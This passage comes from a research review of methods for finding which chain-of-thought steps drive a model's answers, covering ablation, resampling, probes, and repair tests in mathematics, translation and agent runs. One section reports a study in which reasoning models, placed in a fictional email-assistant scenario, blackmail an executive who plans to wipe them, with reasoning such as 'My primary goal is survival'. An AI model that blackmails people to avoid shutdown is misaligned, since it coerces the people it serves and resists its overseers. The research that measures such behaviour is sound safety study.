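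The ranking does carry information. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B, and the model kept most of its accuracy when it answered from the remaining steps. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

But a low score is weak evidence that the model did not need a step. The chain stops right after the step, so an essential early step can score near zero because the model is still far from the answer. In Garcia's test, Qwen 2.5-3B was right only 2% of the time after its first step. If corrupting that step reduced this to zero, the difference would be only 0.02, however much the rest of the chain depended on it. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average.

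The score also doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. A false step that pulls the model away from its answer can get the same score as a true step that supports that answer. To find the errors that change the answer, a researcher would need to know the sign of each of the two effects and measure the model's confidence in the right answer, since the model's own answer may be wrong.

### Steps that can replace each other

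Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, altered single steps in the chains of five reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on the model's accuracy. The researchers did not insert false statements, which could do more damage than a missing step.

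Nikankin and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy that lets the model recover the answer from other steps when one is missing. Suppose a chain about pens includes a count by multiplication and another by addition, and the model needs to see at least one of them to get the bill right. The table compares this case with one where the model needs both steps, such as a count and a price that appear nowhere else.

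| First step | Second step | Right answer if either step is enough | Right answer if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Removed | Kept | Yes | No |
| Kept | Removed | Yes | No |
| Removed | Removed | No | No |

A researcher who removes one step at a time sees only the first three rows. If either step is enough to reach the right answer, both look unnecessary, even though removing them together makes the answer wrong.

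Correcting an error may also fail to change the answer. If a chain gives the wrong count of 24 twice and someone corrects only one copy, the model may still use the other. Finished chains are especially prone to this because later lines repeat earlier results.

Testing pairs helps, but a chain of 100 steps has 4,950 of them. Wei and colleagues remove one part at a time by default, which cannot reveal redundancy. A second version of their method also removes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are parts. For 100 parts, that covers about 2% of the pairs, so it would usually miss any particular redundant pair. They then fit a model that adds up the parts' separate effects. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, fitting it to all four rows of the "either step is enough" column gives each step an effect of 0.5. That correctly indicates that both steps matter, but not that one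 can replace the other.

### Which steps are enough

Nikankin and colleagues looked for small sets of steps from which the model could still answer, rather than testing the effect of removing one step. They used mathematics problems that the model solved with its chain but usually failed without it, which meets Garcia's first control. They called a set sufficient if at least four of five sampled answers were right. The set also had to be text that the model was reasonably likely to write, because otherwise the single line "The answer is 72" would qualify.

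They first deleted every step that stated the answer or was sufficient by itself to produce it, which also deals with the answer-line problem. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HARP, a collection of competition problems, only 938 of 2,808 chains were still sufficient afterwards, compared with 2,430 of 3,578 for GPT-OSS-20B. The study therefore covers only chains that remain sufficient without such steps, and these may be more redundant than most.

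Next, they found the shortest opening part of each chain that was sufficient, which averaged 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set. They then tried to delete steps from this opening one by one, and kept a deletion only if the remaining steps still met both conditions. They compared three ways of choosing which steps to delete first:

| Order of deletion | Average share of the opening left at the end |
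|---|---|
| Least influential first, measured inside the model | 18% to 31% |
| Random | 22% to 33% |
| Least important first, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the text | 31% to 43% |

In every case, the model could answer from less than half of the opening. The internal measure, which estimates how strongly each step affects the probabilities of later ones, left the smallest set in nine of ten comparisons. But it beat a random order only slightly, and the text judge did worse than random.

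Which steps remain can depend on the order in which the search tries to delete them. In the redundant pens chain, if the search tries the multiplication first, it deletes that step and must then keep the addition. If it tries the addition first, it keeps the multiplication. A deleted step may therefore be as useful as one that was kept. Partly to get cleaner labels, Nikankin and colleagues labelled steps as removable only if their influence measure excluded them at the start, and left steps deleted during the later search unlabelled. None of these tests shows whether the model would have written a deleted idea again, because they give it no chance to do so.

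### Predicting importance from text and from activations

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a step's importance can be detected before the model writes the rest of the chain. They trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones using only activations from the step itself, which reflect the text up to that point. The probes were right at least about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text instead, was right at most about 60% of the time, even when it could see the whole chain.

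The internal influence measure helped produce the labels, so the probes might only have learned to reproduce that measure. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, and these probes were still right 75% to 83% of the time. Probes that used one model's activations also predicted which steps were important to another model about as well as probes that used the other model's own activations. Importance therefore seems to depend largely on the content of the chain and less on which model reads it.

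The gap between 80% and 60% overstates the advantage of activations over text, because the probes learned from labelled examples and Gemini had none. ModernBERT, a smaller language model that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same task with the full context, is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probes.

Gemini's task also differed somewhat from what the labels measured. Its instructions defined a step as essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it, or if the answer would no longer follow. The labels recorded whether the model still gave the right answer without the step. A step can be necessary to the written argument even though the model gets the right answer without it, if the model can work out the missing result itself.

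## Resampling the model's own steps

An error that a researcher inserts into a chain may be one the model would never make. Resampling avoids this because the model writes every version of the step. The researcher cuts the chain just before a step and lets the model continue many times, each time with a new version of the step. The researcher then cuts the chain just after the original step, samples more continuations, and compares the answers in the two groups.

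### How far a sentence moves the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence.

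They compared the answers using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of rollouts that give answer *x* when the model rewrites the sentence, and *q*(*x*) the share when the sentence stays. Then

importance = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

summed over all answers. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In the pens example, the share of "yes" falls from 90% to 20% after the slip to 24, so its importance (with natural logarithms) is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15.

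A rewritten sentence often repeats the original in other words, which makes the original look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They judge this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance.

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, matter more than calculations and recalled facts. When the researchers instead stopped the chain and forced an immediate answer, calculations affected the answer most. The two results are compatible. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculation in every rollout, so resampling measures the calculation's effect as part of the plan's.

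One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), so the answer is 19. The chance of a right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, the most important sentence in the repair, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The model doesn't explain its mistake until sentence 66.

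The KL measure has two drawbacks for studying errors. It has no sign, so a sentence that makes the right answer more likely scores much like one that makes it less likely. Raising the share of "yes" from 20% to 90% gives a score of about 1.36. Du and colleagues add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose the school wants the exact bill, and half of the rollouts give 72 dollars with or without a given sentence. If the sentence only swaps the shares of two wrong answers, from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, it still scores about 0.42.

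The filter for meaning may also remove the comparison that matters most, between an error and its correction. "3 × 12 = 24" and "3 × 12 = 36" differ by one number and probably have similar embeddings. If so, the filter discards the corrected versions of the line, and the error is compared with sentences that do something else.

### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence once may have little effect because the model expresses the same idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this as *resilience*. They resample from the sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives.

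They then estimate the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which its content never returns. This can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the model misreads the price of a pen as 1 dollar, and that it answers correctly 5% of the time with the misreading and 95% of the time without it. If the misreading returns in 80% of rollouts after someone removes it, the chance of a right answer rises from 5% to only 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23, or 23%. The gain looks like 18 percentage points, but keeping the misreading out altogether would gain 90.

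Macar and colleagues applied the method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 chains that led to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient kind of sentence in all four models, surviving about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the decision (their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The ordinary measure gave all kinds of sentence roughly similar scores.

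This refined measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens later in them. A rollout that ends quickly has fewer chances to repeat an idea, so the selected rollouts may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Sampled and inserted sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared on-policy with off-policy edits. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from a different chain, by either the same model or another one. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

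Off-policy sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail only slightly, and in no consistent direction. Sampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results. The sampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more specific. One sampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to a particular idea in the chain, while a handwritten one read "Actually, I'm not sure about this."

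The researchers also examined the text immediately after each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Another chain by the same model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

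In mathematics the model ignored sampled sentences most often, but their average effect was slightly larger than that of the others (3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59, on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The evidence that off-policy edits have weak effects therefore comes mainly from decisions in fictional scenarios, so it doesn't show that experiments with inserted mathematical errors underestimate the harm.

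### The few steps that change the odds

Du and colleagues use the advantage, which can be positive or negative. They had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer each of 180 mathematics problems from six collections ten times in ordinary mode. The smallest model also answered problems from three of the collections in thinking mode, which produces much longer chains. At every step, the researchers sampled 50 rollouts and counted how many reached the same answer as the original chain.

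Fifty rollouts are too few to detect a change of 0.1 at a single step, so Du and colleagues pool neighbouring steps. If the chance stays level for 25 steps, those steps together supply 1,250 rollouts for estimating it. A changepoint algorithm divides each chain into level stretches. A stretch with *K* matching answers in *N* rollouts has the cost

−[*K* log(*K*/*N*) + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *K*/*N*)],

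and each boundary between stretches adds a fixed penalty. The algorithm chooses the division with the lowest total.

Suppose that 45 of 50 rollouts match at each of five steps, and 35 of 50 at each of the next five. The negative log-likelihood is 250.2 with all ten steps as one stretch, and 81.3 + 152.7 = 234.0 with a division in the middle. The reduction of 16.2 is larger than the penalty, which was 6 for most of the data, so the algorithm places a boundary there.

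Du and colleagues call a step *consequential* if there is at least a 95% probability that the chance changed by more than 0.1 at that step, and the evidence points to that step alone. Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 met these conditions, with a median change of about 0.31. When the researchers selected steps using half of the rollouts, 97% to 99% met the criterion again in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested each step separately. But the method misses many moderate effects. In simulations, it found 96% of changes of 0.3 but only about half of those of 0.15.

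Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of steps in a test set of the smallest model's chains in ordinary mode and about 0.5% in thinking mode. They can also look like steps that have no effect. In the geometry chain mentioned earlier, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which didn't change its chance of giving its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and that chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

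Some of this rarity follows from arithmetic. Just before a step, the chance of a right answer already averages over everything the model might write next, so rises and falls must balance on average. The squared changes in a chain therefore add up, on average, to at most *V*(1 − *V*), where *V* is the chance at the start. A change of more than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to this sum, so a chain that starts at *V* = 0.5 can contain at most 25 such changes on average, however long it is, and one that starts at 0.98 at most about two. A similar but looser limit applies to the chance of reaching the original answer. Long chains must have a low share of consequential steps, which may explain much of the difference between the two modes.

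The limit is also consistent with the difference between easy and hard problems. Almost all chains on the harder AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer did on GSM8K and MATH-500, which the models solved more often.

Du and colleagues also found that larger models and thinking mode improve accuracy mainly by producing more chains whose chance of success is high from the first step. The share of such chains rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and the largest model. A high chance at the start only shows that the model will usually succeed by reasoning, so Du and colleagues go too far when they describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, point out that a stretch of reasoning where the chance of success doesn't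 change may contain a long multiplication that the model does reliably but still needs to do.

Wrong answers tended to develop more gradually in thinking mode than in ordinary mode. In thinking mode, the chance of the eventual wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong chains, and a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24%. In ordinary mode, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in 48% to 56% of wrong chains. Many wrong answers in thinking mode may therefore have no single decisive error. In the wrong chains from ordinary mode, statements of the final answer were more likely to be consequential than any other kind of step. Du and colleagues think this suggests that the model often made the answer up at the end.

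### Whether the text reveals which steps matter

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading. Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, served as judges. Each received the question, a target answer, the full response and one step from it, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using the measured chances from other problems.

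They scored both with the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards a ranking that puts consequential steps at the top. Random guessing scores about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential. The labels contain noise, so even the advantages measured from half of the rollouts scored only about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the five collections used for training the critics and 0.080 on a sixth. The critics did better, but mainly on chains with wrong answers:

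| Fine-tuned critics | Chains with wrong answers | Chains with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Area achievable given the noise | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the top-ranked 0.5% (stronger critics) | 55% to 60% | 8% to 16% |

Du and colleagues caution that the critics may have done well on wrong chains by recognising statements of the final answer, which are easy to spot and often consequential in those chains.

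The table concerns the chance of reaching the model's own answer. Finding harmful errors requires knowing their effect on the chance of a *right* answer, which proved harder to predict. On problems from the five training collections, the largest Qwen3.6 model scored only 0.013, and the other judges did no better than guessing. The critics scored 0.028 to 0.092, against an achievable score of about 0.60. The judges were fairly small, so frontier models might do better, but these results are still a reason to distrust a reader who calls an error harmless without running any continuations.

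### The effect of an error and the effect of its position

None of these measures asks whether a step is true. A step can score highly because it comes at a point where the model might take very different routes, and a false statement in that step may have nothing to do with the score. In this invented example, the model is about to choose a method for a geometry problem:

| Next step | Share of samples | Chance of a right answer afterwards |
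|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, with a correct side remark | 30% | 0.85 |
| Coordinates, with a false side remark | 20% | 0.80 |
| A different method | 50% | 0.30 |

The chance before the step is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.565. The step with the false remark looks helpful because its advantage is 0.80 − 0.565 = +0.235. Its counterfactual importance would probably also be high, because the filter for meaning would leave mainly the different method for comparison. But correcting the remark would raise the chance by only 0.05.

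To isolate the effect of the error, a researcher has to group the sampled steps by method, then compare the true and false steps within each group. This comparison uses only on-policy text. It fails when the model almost never writes the true version of a step, as with a habitual misreading, and the researcher must then supply the correction.

In real chains too, a drop in the chance of a right answer doesn't prove that the model made an error. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 rollouts from each of many points in chains on competition problems. In one chain, Qwen2.5-7B applied a standard inequality to find a minimum. The step was not necessarily wrong, but its bound was too loose to settle the problem, and the chance of a right answer fell sharply. The chance recovered when the model identified a symmetry.

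Bachmann and colleagues also found correct answers that didn't depend on the reasoning before them. In one chain by Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of a correct answer stayed flat until the model guessed the correct answer, 80, without deriving it. Such late jumps occurred in 0% to 20% of the chains that reached a correct answer on AIME 2024, depending on the model. An earlier error in such a chain may have no effect on the answer simply because the model didn't use its reasoning to reach it.

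### What a zero advantage can hide

An advantage of zero is easily mistaken for proof that an error is harmless, but it can arise in several ways.

An error may be redundant because the chain already contains the same false statement. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle cases where other parts of the chain would produce a sentence's effect anyway.

If the model almost always repairs an error later, the error's advantage is near zero even if each repair takes hundreds of words. The same error could lower the chance of a correct answer under a tighter limit on length. The changepoint method can also miss a dangerous error that the model happened to repair at once. It requires each level stretch to contain at least two measured points, so it never labels a drop that the next step reverses. Du and colleagues found few such cases, fewer than 0.5% of the number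 of consequential steps.

A hint in the prompt may also determine the answer before the model starts reasoning. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes and asked it whether each writer had behaved wrongly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. After such a hint, a false step can have little effect on the answer, but the reasoning as a whole may still be a poor justification for it.

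### Where a wrong chain becomes unrecoverable

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, apply rollouts directly to wrong answers. They used hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each point in a wrong chain, they take the highest chance of success at that point or any later one:

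*V\**(*t*) = max of *V*(*t′*) over all *t′* ≥ *t*.

A chain becomes unrecoverable at the first step where *V\** is 0.1 or less. Because *V\** is the maximum over later points, a temporary dip doesn't count. If a chain sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then builds on the error, it becomes unrecoverable at the step with the sign error.

Resampling divides wrong chains into three groups. In a *capability gap*, the model has almost no chance of a right answer even before it starts, so every error has an advantage near zero. In a *near miss*, a right answer remains within reach at every measured point. The remaining chains become unrecoverable partway through. Capability gaps were the most common for both models, and fewer than half of the wrong chains were recoverable at the start. Resampling can't show whether a correction from outside would help.

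The step where recovery is lost may not be the most damaging one. Suppose an error lowers the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.30, and the next two steps lower it to 0.25 and then 0.05. The definition selects the last step, although the first error lowered the chance three times as much. This probably happens often, because Subhnil and colleagues found that the best reachable chance of success was usually already low just before the selected step. Each of their steps is at least 400 tokens long, so a selected step may contain many statements.

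### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average chain in the study by Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 rollouts at each sentence means generating 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original chain, the total is some 30 million tokens for one chain.

Researchers can use fewer rollouts by searching for the point where recovery is lost. Subhnil and colleagues check every second step of a chain, then narrow down the interval that contains this point. On stored data, the search came within two steps of the target in 80.4% of cases. It tested an average of 6.6 points per chain, with four to eight rollouts at most of them. This result somewhat overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the target.

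Researchers can also study kinds of sentence instead of single sentences. To analyse how Qwen3-8B assesses job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. One continuation provides almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the average over a group can be precise. The same design could measure the average effect of a common kind of error, such as a dropped minus sign, but it would not distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

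A trained probe works without rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that light probes on a model's activations can predict the importance scores that resampling gives, using many orders of magnitude less compute. Its argument that the scores must therefore reflect the model's own computation is weaker, because Bogdan and colleagues found that probes can also recognise a sentence's type. A probe might therefore predict importance partly by recognising plans and doubts. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains a probe to tell, after each sentence, whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final guess. This probe uses only the text so far, so it can run while the model is writing.

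Finding the exact step where a chain fails has proved harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the step where the 4-billion-parameter model's chain became unrecoverable. In ten runs, it never beat a rule that picks a late step from the chain's length alone. Averaging several probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues think the results were weak mainly because the labels were noisy, since they came from as few as four rollouts at a point.

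A probe that predicts whether the final answer is right doesn't solve the problem either. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated the answer as probably right in 81% of the wrong chains that had become unrecoverable partway through, and in 47% of near misses.

### Regenerating the end of a chain

A much cheaper form of resampling tests the answer without looking for the faulty step. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and let the model write the ending once more. They then check whether it reaches the same answer. In all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four sets of science and mathematics problems, right answers recurred more often than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were:

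| Problem set | Right answers that recur | Wrong answers that recur |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

The gap may arise partly because a problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so two wrong attempts are less likely to agree than two right ones. A high success rate isn't the only cause, since the model solves only about 34% of the FrontierScience problems on a single attempt.

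Iwase and colleagues use the gap to improve majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. They give an answer more weight if it recurs. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a share π of the chains is right, and right and wrong answers recur at rates *r*_C and *r*_W. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so these votes cancel. With enough chains, the right answer wins if

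π *r*_C > (1 − π) *r*_W, or π > *r*_W / (*r*_C + *r*_W).

With the FrontierScience rates, the right answer would need about 25% of the chains to win the weighted vote, instead of more than half. This figure is only illustrative, because real questions have more than two possible answers and recurrence rates vary between problems. In the experiments, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Recurrence was also the best tested signal for telling right chains from wrong ones in 15 of the 20 combinations.

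Recurrence is still weak evidence about any particular error. Almost 62% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers on AIME recurred, which may be because of an error in the retained part of the chain or a mistake the model repeats each time it writes the ending. A right answer that depends on a false symmetry, like the one in the eigenvalue count, would also recur if the model kept relying on that symmetry.

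## Correcting errors in the text and inside the model

In a repair experiment, researchers correct an error that a model has made and check whether the outcome improves. This is the most direct test of whether an error matters, because it estimates the gain from correction, *Q(s, c)* − *Q(s, e)*, for an error that arose naturally. By contrast, inserted errors usually sit in problems that the model can solve, and resampling seldom produces the correct version of a habitual mistake. However, repair requires someone to find the error and know the correct step. The model also has to rewrite the later lines, or it may copy a result that came from the error.

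In *MAGIC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark false steps in four models' reasoning about photographs and write a correct replacement for each. Five models then continued from the false steps, and in 26% to 47% of cases the continuation contained the annotators' correction. Wu and colleagues did not also have the models continue from the corrected steps for comparison, so their results show how often models repair such errors, but not how much the errors affect their answers.

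### Six edits to a translation chain

Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, edited errors that two models had made while translating. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B each reasoned about 100 English sentences and translated them into seven languages. GPT-5.2 read each reasoning chain and flagged claims that the source sentence did not support, contradictions within the chain, and decisions that the translation did not follow. Some flags may not concern a false step, since a translation can depart from a true chain. GPT-5.2 judged each chain five times, and Bao and Carpuat kept a flag if at least three judgements agreed. They dropped errors that the chain later fixed.

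By this count, 73% of Qwen's chains and 80% of Ministral's contained an error. In one chain, Qwen was translating "a chick's down" into Spanish. It chose *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (down feathers) and used the wrong word in its translation.

Bilingual annotators checked the flags for 30 of Qwen's translations into each of two languages:

| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors that annotators confirmed | 176 of 189 (93%) | 29 of 58 (50%) |
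| Confirmed errors reflected in the translation | 41% | 84% |
| Translations without a major error | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

In Spanish, GPT-5.2 sometimes objected to a reasonable choice of words or applied a grammatical rule more strictly than a native speaker would.

Bao and Carpuat tried six edits:

- *Hedging* puts a warning before the faulty sentence that it should be checked against the source.
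- *Removal* deletes the sentence.
- *Re-reasoning* deletes the sentence and everything after it. The model reads GPT-5.2's explanation of the error and reasons on from that point.
- *One hint* keeps the chain and adds a note about one error.
- *All hints* adds notes about all the errors targeted in that chain.
- *Hindsight* replaces the chain with a new one, which the model writes while looking at a reference translation.

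After each edit, the same model translated the sentence again with its reasoning mode off and the edited chain in its prompt. The table pools the results for German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. For COMET, an automatic score of translation quality on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, it gives the range of changes across the five languages.

| Edit | Qwen: errors resolved | Qwen: change in COMET | Ministral: errors resolved | Ministral: change in COMET |
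|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 3% | −0.001 to 0.000 | 49% | −0.007 to +0.006 |
| Removal | 6% | −0.001 to +0.001 | 54% | −0.001 to +0.003 |
| One hint | 29% | −0.001 to +0.004 | 70% | −0.007 to +0.002 |
| All hints | 31% | −0.001 to +0.003 | 68% | −0.013 to +0.007 |
| Re-reasoning | 53% | −0.012 to 0.000 | 63% | −0.161 to −0.072 |
| Hindsight | 77% | −0.004 to +0.012 | 86% | −0.001 to +0.025 |

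Bao and Carpuat conclude that small corrections do little to improve the translation, and that the models' translations depend only loosely on their stated reasoning. Another possible explanation for Qwen is that its chains average 39 sentences, so the same wrong choice may remain elsewhere after one sentence is edited. Also, about half of the supposed errors in Spanish were not errors.

Ministral's results are harder to interpret. Hedging resolved almost half of the errors, even though it corrects nothing. The warning may have made the model check the source, or the model may simply have translated differently the second time. Replaying the unedited chain would distinguish between these explanations, but Bao and Carpuat give no resolution rate for such a replay.

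An error can also disappear without any improvement in the translation. Re-reasoning resolved 63% of Ministral's errors while making its translations much worse. In Urdu, by contrast, hindsight resolved only 1 of Qwen's 399 errors but raised COMET by 0.107, the largest gain in the study.

The stronger edits also add information beyond the correction. A chain written to match a reference translation can contain the right wording for the whole sentence, including parts where the model's reasoning had no error. It is less clear what the hints add, because the main text describes them as phrases from the reference translation, but the prompts in the appendix contain only GPT-5.2's account of the error and an instruction to consult the source.

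Measuring the gain from correction requires replacing the false sentence with a true one and leaving everything else to the model, which none of the six edits does. It also requires two controls. One would replay the original sentence to show how often the outcome changes without a correction. The other would add an equally detailed note about a phrase the model had already understood, to show how much any extra help improves the translation.

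### The decisive error in an agent's run

Repair tests are also useful for AI agents, models that use tools over many steps, because one failed run can contain dozens of actions and several mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns failure into success, and they attribute the failure to the earliest decisive mistake.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts found the decisive errors by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They took about 84 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models were used to label the same logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent, but only 14.2% for naming the step containing the decisive error.

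Those results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, but a higher score on such a benchmark would not necessarily mean better diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes how this can happen. On tasks scored by the final state of a database, most failed agents had left something undone, so no single action was decisive and the label went to the point where the agent gave up. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), by contrast, the decisive steps of hand-built systems cluster near the start, where a central agent plans the task. A model could score well on either kind of benchmark by learning where the labels usually are.

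Some newer methods still rely on judgement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, but does not run the repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the outcomes shift.

Canale and Soulis run the repair itself. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they look up policies, issue refunds and correct stock records. When a run fails, a second model reads all of it, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

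causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the new action and in one of five after the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo, a control that the translation study lacked, removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

Canale and Soulis also limit how much information the repair can add. The second model may change only one action, and the program discards free-text fields such as the reason for a refund, so the model can't pass the agent a plan. Restoring the shop exactly also matters, because a difference in its state could change the outcome by itself. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed situations are good enough for such tests.

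Canale and Soulis tested 13 frontier models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps each. The best model, Grok 4.7, reached a causal repair of 51.3 points, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. There were 5 failures that no model repaired. Forcing one strong model to act at the last step, a shortcut that works on labelled benchmarks, lowered its score by 17.1 points. The scores describe only stubborn failures, because they kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most one of five placebo continuations.

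A repair can succeed at a different step from the one where the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Replacing step 39 with a search for the current policy could prevent the wrong refund. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score credits an effective intervention, which may not coincide with the earliest cause.

### Strengthening or suppressing one feature

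Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and change the activations the model uses to produce the next step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers replaced one component of each layer with a transcoder, which is trained to approximate the same calculation using a small number of active features. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, the researchers drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to detect faulty steps from the shape and strength of these graphs.

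On synthetic arithmetic, the classifier ranked a faulty step above a correct one about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. But only 1.2% of the steps were faulty, and a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 37% of the correct steps, so only about 3 in 100 flagged steps would contain an error.

The researchers used the graphs to correct two errors. In the first, the model was evaluating −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, then treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature just before this step, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and correctly answered −41. In the second, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 too early and answered 105. When the researchers set a multiplication feature to zero at that step, the model added first and correctly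 answered 147.

Both errors affected the answer in these runs, since changing the faulty step changed the answer. But the researchers chose features to suit the operation each problem needed, which is close to telling the model "multiply now" or "don't multiply yet". Strengthening the "multiply now" feature at a step that calls for addition might well cause an error. To test this, they would have to apply the change to correct steps too, and compare it with an equally large change to an unrelated feature. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues present the two cases as a proof of concept.

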